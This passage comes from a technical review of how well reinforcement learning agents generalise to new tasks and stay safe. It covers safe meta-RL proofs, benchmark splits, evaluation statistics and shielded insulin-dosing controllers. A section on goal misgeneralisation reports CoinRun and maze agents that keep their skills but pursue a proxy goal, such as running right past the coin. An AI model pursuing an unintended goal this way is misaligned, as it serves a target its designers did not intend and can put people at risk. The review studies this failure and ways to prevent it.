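As the episodes accumulate, the agent compares its average reward and cost with the predictions. If chance and the known modelling error can't explain the difference, the agent removes the candidate from the list, returns to the cautious policy and tries the next candidate. Otherwise, it raises α in steps until it runs the candidate almost all the time.

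Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs on the new task, including the first, has an expected cost within the limit. The proof assumes that the new task comes from the training distribution and that there is a policy that is safe, with a margin, on every possible task. Their example is a driving policy that avoids all collisions in every task.

Because the limit is on expected cost, a mixture of policies can count as safe even when one of them isn't. Suppose the budget is 5, the cautious policy costs 2 per episode, and the candidate costs 20. If the agent runs the candidate in one episode out of six, the average cost is exactly 5, so the mixture satisfies the constraint even though the candidate's episodes cost four times the budget.

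The theorem also needs a great deal of simulation. Its probability of failure is at most

26δ + 9δ ln C,

where the user chooses δ, and C is the smallest number of representatives that would cover all but a fraction δ of the distribution. With δ = 0.001 and C = 100, this comes to about 7%, and training would start by drawing (ln δ)²/δ², or nearly 48 million tasks. In addition, ε has to be far smaller than the safety margin. At the discount factor of 0.9 that Ni and Kamgarpour use in their experiment, it can be at most about 1/1,500 of the margin.

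C is small if most tasks are close to a typical one, but hidden hazards make it enormous. In the 9 by 9 room with 25 hazards, two layouts that differ in a single hazard differ by 1 in the cost of a cell, so neither can represent the other. If all layouts were equally likely, the method would need almost as many representatives as there are layouts, and the hazards alone can be placed in more than 10²⁰ ways. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that training offers little benefit when C is large. They also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm needs substantially fewer samples from the new task than theirs.

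Their experiment used a much easier kind of variation. In a 7 by 7 grid, the agent had to reach a goal without spending too much time in unsafe cells, and its moves sometimes went in a random direction. The tasks differed only in how often this happened. The best route was a shortcut between the unsafe cells when moves were reliable, and a longer path around the edge when they weren't. A cautious policy was easy to find, because any policy that is safe when moves are least reliable is also safe in all the other tasks.

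Ni and Kamgarpour ran their method and three others, including SafeMeta, on ten new tasks. All four stayed within the limit. While learning, their method lost about half as much reward as the best of the other three.

### The probability of never entering an unsafe state

A limit on expected cost allows an agent to enter dangerous states as long as it doesn't do so too often. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) argue in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* that such a limit is often unsuitable for real applications. They want the agent to satisfy its constraints in every state it visits, with high probability.

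Whether a state is safe to be in can depend on what the agent knows. A robot at a junction is in little danger if it knows which corridor has a hole in the floor, and in great danger if it doesn't. Li and colleagues therefore combine the robot's physical state with its *belief*, the probability it gives to each possible task, and call the pair an *information state*. For each information state s, they define V(s) as the highest achievable probability of never entering an unsafe physical state. It satisfies

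V(s) = g(s) × max over actions of E[V(next information state)],

where g(s) is 1 if the current physical state is safe and 0 if it isn't. After each action, the agent uses what it observes to update its belief by Bayes' rule, so the next information state already includes anything it has learned.

Suppose the hole is equally likely to be in the left or the right corridor. If the robot picks one at random, it has a 50% chance of staying safe. If it first uses a sensor that identifies the safe corridor 90% of the time, its chance rises to 90%. Using the sensor first therefore scores higher under the formula, even though it earns no reward.

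This equation can have more than one solution, which makes V hard to learn. Li and colleagues therefore use a discounted version, which is the probability of staying safe in an episode that has a small chance of ending after each step. As this chance approaches zero, the discounted value of any fixed policy approaches its true probability of staying safe forever. When the chance is fixed, though, the two can differ greatly. If each step has a 1% chance of ending the episode, a robot certain to crash at step 500 still has a discounted value of 99.3%.

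The theory assumes a finite number of possible tasks and actions, a correct starting belief and exact updates. Under these assumptions, V is the highest achievable probability of staying safe for the whole run, from the first step, on a task drawn from that starting belief. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that this probability is high, and for the robot at the junction it is only 50% if the robot has no sensor.

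Li and colleagues' practical algorithm, ISDAC, replaces the exact quantities with neural networks. At each step, it works as follows:

1. An encoder like the one in PEARL turns the agent's experience so far into a distribution over task codes, and the agent draws one code.
2. A task policy proposes an action that should earn a high reward.
3. A safety critic estimates the discounted probability of staying safe after that action.
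4. If the estimate is below a threshold, a separate safety policy chooses the action instead.

The agent takes the safety policy's action even if that action is also below the threshold. The belief and the critic are both learned approximations, so the theorems don't guarantee that ISDAC is safe.

Li and colleagues tested ISDAC on two versions of the running robot HalfCheetah. One had only two tasks, running forwards and running backwards, with a speed limit of 6. The other had 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks, with target speeds between 0 and 3 and a speed limit of 1.5, so about half the targets were above the limit. ISDAC kept violations near zero in both versions and achieved a competitive return. PEARL didn't account for the limit, and adding a cost penalty to it reduced violations but didn't come close to eliminating them.

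However, the speed limit was the same in every task within each version. ISDAC had to learn what speed each task rewarded, but it never had to discover a new hazard. The experiment is good evidence that the agent can obey a familiar rule when a new task rewards breaking it. It hardly tests the situation at the junction, where the agent doesn't know what is dangerous. That uncertainty is the main reason the theory includes beliefs.

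### SafeMeta in other researchers' experiments

SafeMeta's anytime-safety guarantee is that the expected cost will stay within the budget as long as the assumptions hold. It doesn't require the cost to fall. If the budget is 5 and the starting policy has a cost of 3, SafeMeta can keep the cost at 3 or let it rise to 5. Its failure to reduce violations in the SafeVelocity tests by Moeini and colleagues is therefore not by itself a breach of the guarantee.

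SafeMeta's results also didn't vary with the budget, which ranged from 0 to 5. Unless its cost per episode was close to zero, it probably exceeded the smallest budgets. But if its starting policy already exceeded the budget in those tests, the proof didn't apply to them.

The guarantee assumes that test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. It doesn't cover SafeDarkRoom or SafeDarkMujoco, where the test layouts come from a different distribution. It could apply to SafeVelocity, where the test speeds come from the training range, if the starting policy was within the budget, the allowance was zero, the step size was suitable, and the estimates of reward and cost were accurate.

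The SafeVelocity results therefore don't establish whether SafeMeta broke its guarantee, but they do show a practical weakness. SafeMeta did not use its experience to become safer, and users could not make it more cautious by lowering the budget, whereas SCARED's users can.

Ni and Kamgarpour's grid was a fairer test of the guarantee because they gave SafeMeta a starting policy that was safe on every task. SafeMeta stayed safe on all ten new tasks, which supports the proof in an easy case where the tasks differed in one number. Li and colleagues left SafeMeta out of their comparison because they could not get it to perform satisfactorily within their limit on interactions. They suggest that it may need too much data, which would be a serious drawback on a real robot.

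### A certificate for scoring agents

In *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) use tools from formal verification to evaluate agents on new tasks. They argue that running an agent in many new environments and counting its successes takes a lot of resources and doesn't show which actions caused a failure.

Their tasks are *reach-avoid* tasks, in which the agent has to reach a goal without entering an unsafe state. The tasks form a sequence, and each one shifts the start, the goal or both by a fixed amount. In one example, a car has to drive around an obstacle that stays in place while the car's start and goal both move one unit to the left from each task to the next.

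A *certificate* is a function that assigns a number to each state in each task. The number must be zero or more in safe states along a set of example runs, and negative in every unsafe state. Along each successful run, it must fall by at least a fixed amount per step until the car reaches the goal. It must be lower at the start of each task than at the previous task's goal.

If the certificate starts at 10 and falls by at least 1 per step without going below zero, the car must reach the goal within about 10 steps. It can't hit the obstacle on the way, because the certificate is negative there. Subramanian and colleagues use this argument to prove that if a certificate exists for a set of example runs, all those runs succeed.

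In practice, the certificate is a recurrent network trained on successful runs and crashes that a planner supplies from the first 4 or 5 tasks in the sequence. Each agent is then tested on 6 or 15 later tasks, and the test measures the percentage of states in which the agent violates the certificate's conditions.

Subramanian and colleagues compared ten algorithms in this way, including MAML and PPO, in simulated driving and robot-arm environments. In all their experiments, algorithms with fewer violations solved more of the unseen tasks. Most algorithms did badly when there were obstacles, with violations above 90% in some runs. Without obstacles, methods built to generalise did better, but standard methods such as PPO still did badly. They gave MAML no gradient steps on the new tasks, so its results don't show how well it adapts.

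Part of the link between violations and failures comes from the scoring rule, which counts every step after a collision as a violation. If the car crashes at step 3 of a 30-step episode, it fails the task and has violations in over 90% of its steps, even if its first two were faultless. The tasks without obstacles give better evidence that the certificate measures more than collisions, although an agent that makes no progress toward the goal will still violate the conditions and fail the task.

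The method tests generalisation better, but it doesn't prove that an agent is safe. The theorem covers the example runs, not the agent under evaluation, and the trained network may not satisfy the conditions exactly. The percentage also doesn't distinguish danger from lack of progress. A car parked at a safe distance from the obstacle harms nothing, but it violates the requirement that the certificate fall at every step. The main advantage over a success rate is that the violations show where in a run the agent went wrong. Subramanian and colleagues note that the method needs good example runs that represent the wider range of tasks, and that such runs may not be available in complex environments.

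### Whether anyone can check the assumptions

A proof's assumptions are hardest to verify when tasks are new. To use Ni and Kamgarpour's theorem in a home, an engineer would have to know that the kitchen comes from the training distribution and that the cautious policy is safe in every kitchen the distribution can produce. The obvious way to find out is to examine many real kitchens, which brings back the problem the proof was supposed to solve. Ni and Kamgarpour leave changes in the distribution to future work.

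Defenders of proofs can reply that a stated assumption can at least be checked. If a proof covers floors within a certain range of friction, an engineer can measure the floor before switching on the robot. A good test score also depends on the new task being like the test tasks, but nobody can tell from the score which similarities matter. When the hazards in SafeDarkRoom move from the centre to the edges, anyone who knows SafeMeta's assumptions can tell before the test that its guarantee won't apply.

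Ni and Kamgarpour's agent carries out a partial check while it runs by comparing its results with the predictions for each candidate. If the assumptions hold, it almost never removes the best candidate, so an empty list of candidates would be a strong sign that the new task lies outside the training distribution. But the agent can make this comparison only by acting on the real task. If the cautious policy is unsafe in a new kitchen, the robot may break dishes before it has enough data to notice.

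## Is a held-out task really new?

Proving something about new tasks requires an assumption about how they relate to the training tasks, and so does interpreting a test score. Researchers can easily leave a task out of training, but it is harder to show that it requires something the agent hasn't already learned.

Moeini and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dark room whose floor is divided like a chessboard. Suppose the goal is always on a black square during training and always on a white one during the test. Every test goal is then new. But each move up, down, left or right takes the agent to a square of the other colour, so an agent that has learned to search the black squares has also learned to reach the white ones.

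*Interpolation* means testing inside the range that training covered, and *extrapolation* means testing outside it. Moeini and colleagues argue that success in earlier dark-room experiments may have required only interpolation, because the training and test goals were scattered over the same map. One of those experiments used 65 of the 81 cells for training. If researchers choose the 65 at random, a held-out cell away from the walls has a 99.9% chance of being next to at least one training goal.

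The number of new tasks also depends on how researchers define a task. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov and colleagues list 45 Meta-World jobs as training tasks, although they tested the agent on goal positions that weren't used in training. Without demonstrations, the agent reached 85% of the expert's score on these jobs. Under the ML1 protocol, the same result would count as success on held-out tasks.

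### Four ways to divide the tasks

The simplest method is to draw the test tasks at random. In seed-based benchmarks such as Procgen, researchers can control little besides the number of training levels. Kirk and colleagues think that training an agent on all the levels except a few random ones tests little beyond whether it has memorised its training levels. They would still make this the standard protocol for all of reinforcement learning, because the usual alternative is to test agents in the environment where they trained.

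Withholding a range of values is stricter. *Vintix II* includes Industrial-Benchmark, a simulated plant that runs under different setpoints. A setpoint is an operating condition the agent can't change, such as the load on a power station. If an agent trains on setpoints from 0 to 75 and is tested on 80 to 100, for example, every test value lies outside the training range. SafeVelocity is easier in this respect. Its speeds range from 0.5 to 1.0 times a base speed, in steps of 0.05, so an agent tested on a held-out 0.70 has usually trained on 0.65 or 0.75.

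An agent may score low on a withheld range because it failed to transfer what it learned, or because high setpoints are harder to manage. Researchers could check this by reversing the split, training the agent on high setpoints and testing it on low ones.

A benchmark can also withhold combinations. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, an agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. It never trains with low friction and low gravity together. A test with both at 0.5 measures whether the agent can combine what it learned about each.

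Kirk and colleagues call this *combinatorial interpolation*, but their two definitions of the term don't quite agree. One requires only that each value appeared somewhere in training. The other requires the test task to lie in the *convex hull* of the training tasks, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. In this example, the hull is a triangle in which friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5, so the task with both at 0.5 is well outside it. The same test can therefore count as interpolation when we look at each factor separately and as extrapolation when we look at them together.

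Finally, researchers can withhold whole kinds of task, as Meta-World does. Kinds of task have no natural order, so a new one can't fall between two training tasks. Kirk and colleagues, following Ke and colleagues, expect interpolation on an ordered scale to be easiest, followed by new combinations, values beyond the training range, and entirely new kinds. They see no reason to expect standard methods to handle values absent from training. Success would require prior knowledge, built-in assumptions about how tasks vary, or adaptation during the test.

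Some of the 46 held-out tasks in *Vintix II* are familiar jobs with new parameter values, and others are new kinds of job. The agent did about as well without demonstrations as with them in eight of the ten domains. It did worse without them in Meta-World and in Bi-DexHands, a set of tasks for two robotic hands. In both of these domains, the held-out tasks are different jobs from those in training. Bi-DexHands is also harder for other reasons, including its more complex controls and small number of training tasks. Still, an average over all 46 tasks would hide this difference, which matters to anyone who wants an agent to learn new jobs.

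### From the centre to the edge

Moeini and colleagues wanted a test that an agent couldn't pass by interpolation. In SafeDarkRoom and SafeDarkMujoco, the probability of placing a hazard at a point depends on its distance d from the centre of the map:

training: probability proportional to exp(−αd)

testing: probability proportional to exp(αd)

The number α is positive and controls how strongly the hazards gather at the centre or the edge. Goals follow the same pattern.

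Moeini and colleagues use the *total variation distance* to show that the training and test tasks differ. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Moeini and colleagues prove that the distance between the training and test tasks approaches 1 as α goes to infinity.

However, their experiments used α = 0.5. On the 9 by 9 grid, the formulas then give a distance of about 0.49 between the training and test distributions of a single location, such as the goal's, so the two distributions overlap by about 51%. The average goal is 2.6 cells from the centre in training and 4.1 in the test. The outermost ring of cells contains 18% of the training goals and 62% of the test goals, so the agent has often practised with goals at the edge. For a single goal, the test mostly makes edge positions more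 common.

These figures use straight-line distance, as Moeini and colleagues do in their main text, but their proof uses squared distance. With squared distance and the same α, the overlap would fall below 0.1%, and about 94% of the test goals would be in the four corner cells. The two versions would be very different benchmarks, so interpreting the results requires knowing which one the published code uses.

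Test rooms differ from training rooms more in their whole layouts than in single cells. A hazard near the edge is common in training, but a room where most of the 25 hazards are near the edge is rare. The 51% therefore understates how unfamiliar a whole test room is, and the shift is real even when distance is measured in a straight line.

Completely separating the training and test goals would make a poor benchmark. As α grows, the training goals all move to the centre cell and the test goals to the corners. The agent starts in the centre, so it would have nothing to search for during training. A useful split needs enough variety in training to teach the agent how to explore, which means accepting some overlap. Reporting the overlap at the chosen α would therefore be more informative than a proof about the limit as α goes to infinity.

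The goals and hazards also move outward together, so if an agent does badly, it is hard to tell whether it searched in the wrong places or expected the hazards to be somewhere else. Researchers could separate the two causes by moving only the goals in one test and only the hazards in another. These tests might show that an agent copes well with unfamiliar goal positions but relies heavily on hazards being where they were in training.

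### A test set that was nearly solved

ALFWorld is a simulated household where an agent reads descriptions of its surroundings and types commands. Its official test consists of new tasks of the same six types used in training. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, on successful demonstrations, which is supervised rather than reinforcement learning. The model solved 94.1% of the test tasks, compared with 89.6% for a rule-based expert, which left little room for improvement on this test.

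They then divided the task types into easy and hard ones. They fine-tuned four models on the easy types only and tested them on new tasks of both. In a second version, the models could also consult two stored records of earlier attempts, and they practised using such records during training. For the hard tasks, the records came from an expert's attempts at the same types of task. The success rates, in per cent, were:

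| Model | Easy types | Hard types | Hard types, with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 98.6 | 34.4 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 61.6 | 1.6 | 73.8 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 86.3 | 21.3 | 90.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 98.6 | 23.0 | 91.8 |

Two models solved nearly all the new tasks of the easy types but only about a quarter to a third of the hard ones. Anyone who tested them only on new tasks of familiar types would have greatly overestimated how well they could handle a new household job.

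Splitting tasks by difficulty makes the test tasks both harder and less familiar, so a drop in performance could have either cause. Before fine-tuning, Ministral solved 8.2% of the easy tasks and none of the hard ones. But the results with records suggest that unfamiliarity explains most of the drop. With relevant records, Qwen 2.5-7B did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, where it solved 84.9%. Without fine-tuning, Ministral solved 47.0% of the hard tasks after reading two records from hard types, but only 11.5% after two from easy types.

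Even the hard tasks aren't entirely new. Ferraz and colleagues point out that many of them combine steps that already appear in the easy ones. The split therefore partly tests new combinations of familiar skills, but the models still did badly when they had no records of similar tasks.

### When training on the test set makes no difference

A more direct way to check a split is to train on the test tasks themselves and see how much this helps. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, did this with language models that answer mathematical and medical questions. They trained one copy of a model by reinforcement learning on the official training questions and another on the test questions, then gave both copies the test. They define the *Oracle Performance Gap* as

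(T − R)/T,

where T is the score after training on the test questions and R the score after training on the training questions. If the test questions require something that the training questions don't teach, the gap should be large.

It was close to zero. Across four benchmarks and two sizes of model, it ranged from −0.77% to 1.07%. For the larger model, with 7 billion parameters, the scores in per cent were:

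| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 |

Chen and colleagues found similarly small gaps with a different model family, reinforcement-learning algorithm and kinds of question. They conclude that the training and test questions are probably redundant. If so, a high score shows that the model has learned this kind of question, and it matters very little that the particular questions were new to it.

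But real generalisation would also produce a gap of zero. A model that learns a sound method from the training questions would gain nothing more from practising on the test questions. The best support for this reading is HeadQA, the medical benchmark, where the model improved by 23 points without seeing a test question. However, it had already reached 72.9% after training on a tenth of the training questions. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning to answer in the expected form, which carries over to new questions but isn't medical knowledge.

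A third explanation is the training method. The models received a reward only for a correct final answer, and the algorithm compared five attempts at each question. If all five were wrong, they earned the same reward and the model learned nothing from that question. After training on the MATH test questions, the larger model still got 26% of them wrong. Reinforcement learning on the test set therefore doesn't show how much a model could gain by memorising it, and a small gap is less surprising than it first appears.

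Chen and colleagues support their reading with a comparison to supervised fine-tuning, where the gap was between about 5% and 36%. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because supervised training on the test questions should give very high scores, but in seven of eight cases the model did no better than before training. The smaller model's score on MATH fell from 62.2% to 40.0%. On HeadQA, both models scored the same as before training, to two decimal places, which may be a mistake in the table. If the supervised training damaged the models, we can't learn much from the gaps about how new the test questions are.

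In another experiment, which tests the limits of transfer more directly, they trained models on 2,000 closely related questions and tested them on five groups of questions that were increasingly different in meaning. The larger model improved by 7.25 points on the most similar group, and the gain shrank steadily until it became a loss of 2.5 points on the least similar. The smaller model went from a gain of 2.25 points to a loss of 3.75. Each group had only 80 questions, so a loss of 2.5 points is a net change of two questions, and the steady decline in gains across both models is better evidence than the loss at the end. It suggests that what the models learned transfers to similar questions but not to very different ones, which is compatible with both real generalisation and redundant data.

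The direction of a split also matters. Chen and colleagues trained five models, each on MATH questions of one difficulty level. Training on hard questions helped with easy ones much more than training on easy questions helped with hard ones, but the models' average scores across all levels were nearly the same. ALFWorld's easy-to-hard split is therefore probably harder than a hard-to-easy split would be, even though both hold out the same amount of material.

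Meta-World would probably pass the same check. Standard algorithms could learn most of its tasks when they trained on them directly, while the meta-learning methods succeeded in only about a third of their attempts at the held-out tasks. The gap can't be calculated exactly from these results because the methods differ, but it would be large. Meta-World's held-out tasks require something that these methods didn't learn from the training tasks.

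### Why five test tasks are not enough

Even if every test task is new, a handful of them gives a poor estimate of how an agent will do on others. Suppose an agent has success rates of 100%, 80%, 0%, 0% and 0% on five held-out tasks. The mean is 36%. The standard deviation between tasks is 49.8 points, and for five results the usual 95% t-interval is

36 ± 2.78 × 49.8/√5 = 36 ± 62.

The interval runs from −26% to 98%. A success rate can't be negative, so the formula is a poor fit for such a small and uneven sample. But no other formula can get much more information from two successes and three failures.

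Researchers often respond to uncertainty by training the agent again with more random seeds. This helps with only one source of uncertainty. If T is the number of tasks and S the number of seeds, then approximately

(standard error)² = B/T + W/S,

where B is the variance in success between tasks and W is the variance of the average score between training runs. In the example, B/T is 496. Suppose the average score varies by about 10 points from run to run, so that W is 100. With one seed, the standard error is 24.4 points. With ten seeds it falls to 22.5, and with an unlimited number it would still be 22.3. Fifty equally varied tasks and ten seeds would bring it down to 7.7.

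Running more seeds helps predict how well the method would do if someone retrained it and tested it on the same five tasks. Researchers often want to know this when they compare two algorithms on a fixed benchmark. But the resulting narrow interval is misleading when they use it to support a claim about new tasks in general.

The same limitation applies to Chen and colleagues' reinforcement-learning results, which they report with intervals of 0.3 to 1.3 points on either side of the score. The intervals come from ten repeated evaluations, so they measure how much a model's answers vary from one run to the next. They don't account for the possibility that different test questions would have been easier or harder.

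Ferraz and colleagues compare two methods with a paired test, which looks at the tasks that only one method solved. This is a good way to show that one method beats another on the benchmark. But their 61 hard ALFWorld tasks come from fewer than six types. An agent that can't heat an object will probably fail most tasks that involve heating, so the 61 results aren't independent evidence about new types of task.

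The t-interval also assumes that the test tasks were drawn at random, but Meta-World's were picked by hand. Because they resemble the training tasks, the mean may overestimate performance on household jobs in general, and the five scores can't be used to work out by how much. Even a wide interval covers only the random variation from drawing tasks, not the bias from choosing tasks of one kind.

A designer with fifty tasks could reduce the problem by rotating which ones are held out. The designer would train the agent from scratch ten times, leaving out a different group of five each time, until every task had been held out once. This would give fifty held-out results instead of five, but it would take ten times as much training. The conclusion would no longer depend on which five tasks the designer left out, though it would still apply mainly to tasks like those fifty, because someone chose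 them too.

### What new tasks have to share with old ones

Making the test tasks as different as possible from the training tasks doesn't solve the problem either. Kirk and colleagues point out that it is easy to design test tasks that an agent can't generalise to without strong knowledge of them. Suppose an agent trains in rooms where a green light marks the safe door, but in the test green marks the dangerous one. A sensible agent will choose the green door and fail, because one wrong choice ends the attempt.

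Whether such a test is fair also depends on the protocol. If the agent had several attempts at the same room, it could discover that green now means danger and choose the other door. A split that is hopeless for a zero-shot agent can therefore be a good test of adaptation, if the new task lets the agent find out what has changed. But where a wrong choice does real harm, it may be unacceptable to let the agent learn from even one failed attempt.

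Polubarov and colleagues cite researchers who think adapting to ML45's held-out tasks is unrealistic without extra information. The ALFWorld results give this view some support, because the models did much better once they had records of similar tasks. But earlier methods partly succeeded without demonstrations, which suggests that the training tasks teach something useful, although it doesn't show that an agent could learn every held-out task from them.

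Kirk and colleagues recommend environments that generate some features automatically and let researchers control others. For example, a program might vary a kitchen's layout while the researcher chooses which appliances, materials and hazards appear in training. The researcher could then introduce a new stove, a slippery floor or both, and measure the effect of each. If the agent copes with either change alone but fails when they occur together, the researcher knows to add that combination to its training.

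## Does success on new tasks bring safety with it?

If an agent succeeds on a task that is really new, it must have learned something general about tasks of that kind. An optimist would expect this knowledge to make the agent safer too. A robot that understands a new kitchen well enough to cook there should also know that plates break when they fall. When it does drop a plate, the cause will usually be clumsiness, which should decrease as the robot improves.

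CoinRun fits this view. An agent trained by Cobbe and colleagues got the coin in 98% of new levels, and because the game's obstacles are fatal, it must have avoided all of them in at least those levels. SCARED also became both safer and more successful as it gained experience of a new task.

But the distilled agent that Moeini and colleagues compared with SCARED earned a higher return in SafeDarkMujoco without reducing its cost. A highly skilled agent can also use its skill for the wrong purpose.

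### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got through the levels well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

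Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck. To tell the two apart, they ask whether the agent's path looks more like the pursuit of some goal or the product of an arbitrary fixed rule. In a small grid world, this test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour for an agent that walked to the goal's old position, and 7% for one that had only memorised a route.

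The reward was specified correctly, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favor the first over the second.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of them, but a simple program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.5%. Most of the agent's coins probably lay in its path. Armstrong and colleagues think the extra 3.6 percentage points came from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin slightly less often than a policy that couldn't see it, so the coin may have had some influence on the agent's behavior.

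The agent's real goal was hard to identify even after the test, because two parts of the agent had learned different substitutes for the coin. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. But its critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to standing beside the wall.

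Langosco and colleagues argue that a skilled agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its skill to reach very bad states. In CoinRun, the agent's ability to avoid monsters carried over, since monsters obstruct running right as much as reaching the coin. An agent has no such reason to avoid a hazard that doesn't obstruct its mistaken goal. If the dishwasher was always to the right of the sink in training, a robot in a new kitchen might skilfully load the plates into an oven in that position.

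### Preventing the wrong goal

The simplest remedy is to include training levels where the two goals differ. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. But the designer must first notice that the coin's position matters.

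In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that finds the informative levels automatically. In one of their games, a mouse earns a reward of 1 for finding cheese in a maze. If the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of the training mazes, a mouse that always runs to that corner falls at most 0.01 short of the best average reward. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best average could therefore still produce this mouse.

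Their alternative uses *regret*, which for each maze is

regret = best achievable return − the agent's return.

While the agent trains, a second program keeps choosing the mazes where the agent's regret is highest. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is away from the corner, so the program gives it more mazes like that. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the agent's worst-case regret is within a small amount ε of the minimum, its average return is within ε of the best possible for any mixture of the mazes. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole maze.

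Ordinary training succeeded only when the two goals differed in about 10% of levels in two of the three games, and in about 1% in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower proportions. The results were worse when the best achievable return was hard to estimate. In a game with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated this return from the best result the agent had achieved so far. Given the exact value, the strongest method worked at every proportion above zero tested. If no training level separates the goals, a regret-based method needs some way to create one. It also needs the reward to be correct in the rare levels that separate them.

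Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the goal without any reward from the new levels. Their company's proprietary algorithm compared training images with images from 50 new levels and produced two candidate goals, corresponding to going right and getting the coin. After a person chose the coin goal and the agent practised on new levels, it got the coin in 71.7% of test levels. An agent that pursued both goals without human help reached 65.4%. Both results improve on 59.1%, but even the better agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of test levels.

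In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) try to predict which goal an agent will learn. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one target and then on another. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs. The choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, even for colours or shapes that the second target didn't have. Retraining an agent on a safer goal may therefore leave some of the old goal in place.

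Brown and Young also found that shape usually influenced their agents more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a different maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time. A designer therefore can't assume that agents will always favour the same kind of feature.

### Eight safe controllers and new patients

The CoinRun agents had no separate safety constraint. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested agents that did. Their agents recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes, and the constraint is that blood glucose must not go too low or too high.

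They trained eight safe-learning algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian and CRPO, for three conditions: type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump, and type 2 without one. They used separate policies for children, adolescents and adults. They trained each policy on one patient, then tested it without further training on unseen patients, nine for each condition. The new patients differed in traits the agent couldn't observe directly, such as their sensitivity to insulin and how quickly their bodies absorbed it. Test episodes lasted seven simulated days, compared with one in training, so errors also had more time to build up.

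*Time in range* is the percentage of time that a patient's glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. The *risk index* measures how dangerous the readings outside and near the edges of this range are, and is especially sensitive to low glucose. By its formula, a reading of 50 is about as risky as one of 250, although 50 is only 20 below the range and 250 is 70 above it. Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of safe performance. The averages were:

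| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients (%) | Time in range, new patients (%) | Risk, training patients | Risk, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3 | 75.2 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8 | 74.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
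| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both thresholds on the training patients, but none met either threshold on the new patients. Under CPO, the new patients spent about two and a half more hours a day outside the healthy range than the training patients did. PCPO has the smallest gap between training and test only because it worked badly for both groups.

These failures look more like incompetence than a wrong goal, since a dose that suits one body may not suit another. The optimist may therefore be right about the cause, but patients could be harmed before the agent becomes more competent. Training on one patient is also a severe test, which Kwon and colleagues chose because patient data are often scarce. The gap might be much smaller for an agent trained on a hundred patients, as it was for CoinRun agents trained on more levels.

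### Checking the doses before the patient gets them

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, which checks the agent's recommendations without retraining it. The shield predicts a patient's glucose for up to two hours after each of several likely combinations of dose and meal. To fit the prediction to a new patient, it combines several learned models of glucose dynamics, weighted using that patient's recent data. Kwon and Feng had also worked on the shield for SCARED.

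If the predicted glucose falls below 80 or rises too high, the shield makes that recommendation less likely. The lower clinical limit is 70, which leaves a margin of 10 for errors. Kwon and colleagues prove that if the model has a given probability of overestimating glucose by no more than this margin, an action that passes the check has at least the same probability of keeping glucose above 70.

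The working shield is less strict than the theorem might suggest, because it lowers the probability of a risky action without forbidding it. It also stops making predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80, where small errors could lead it to recommend unnecessary meals repeatedly. Below 60, it blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates. The policy therefore acts without the shield between 60 and 70, even though the patient's glucose is already too low.

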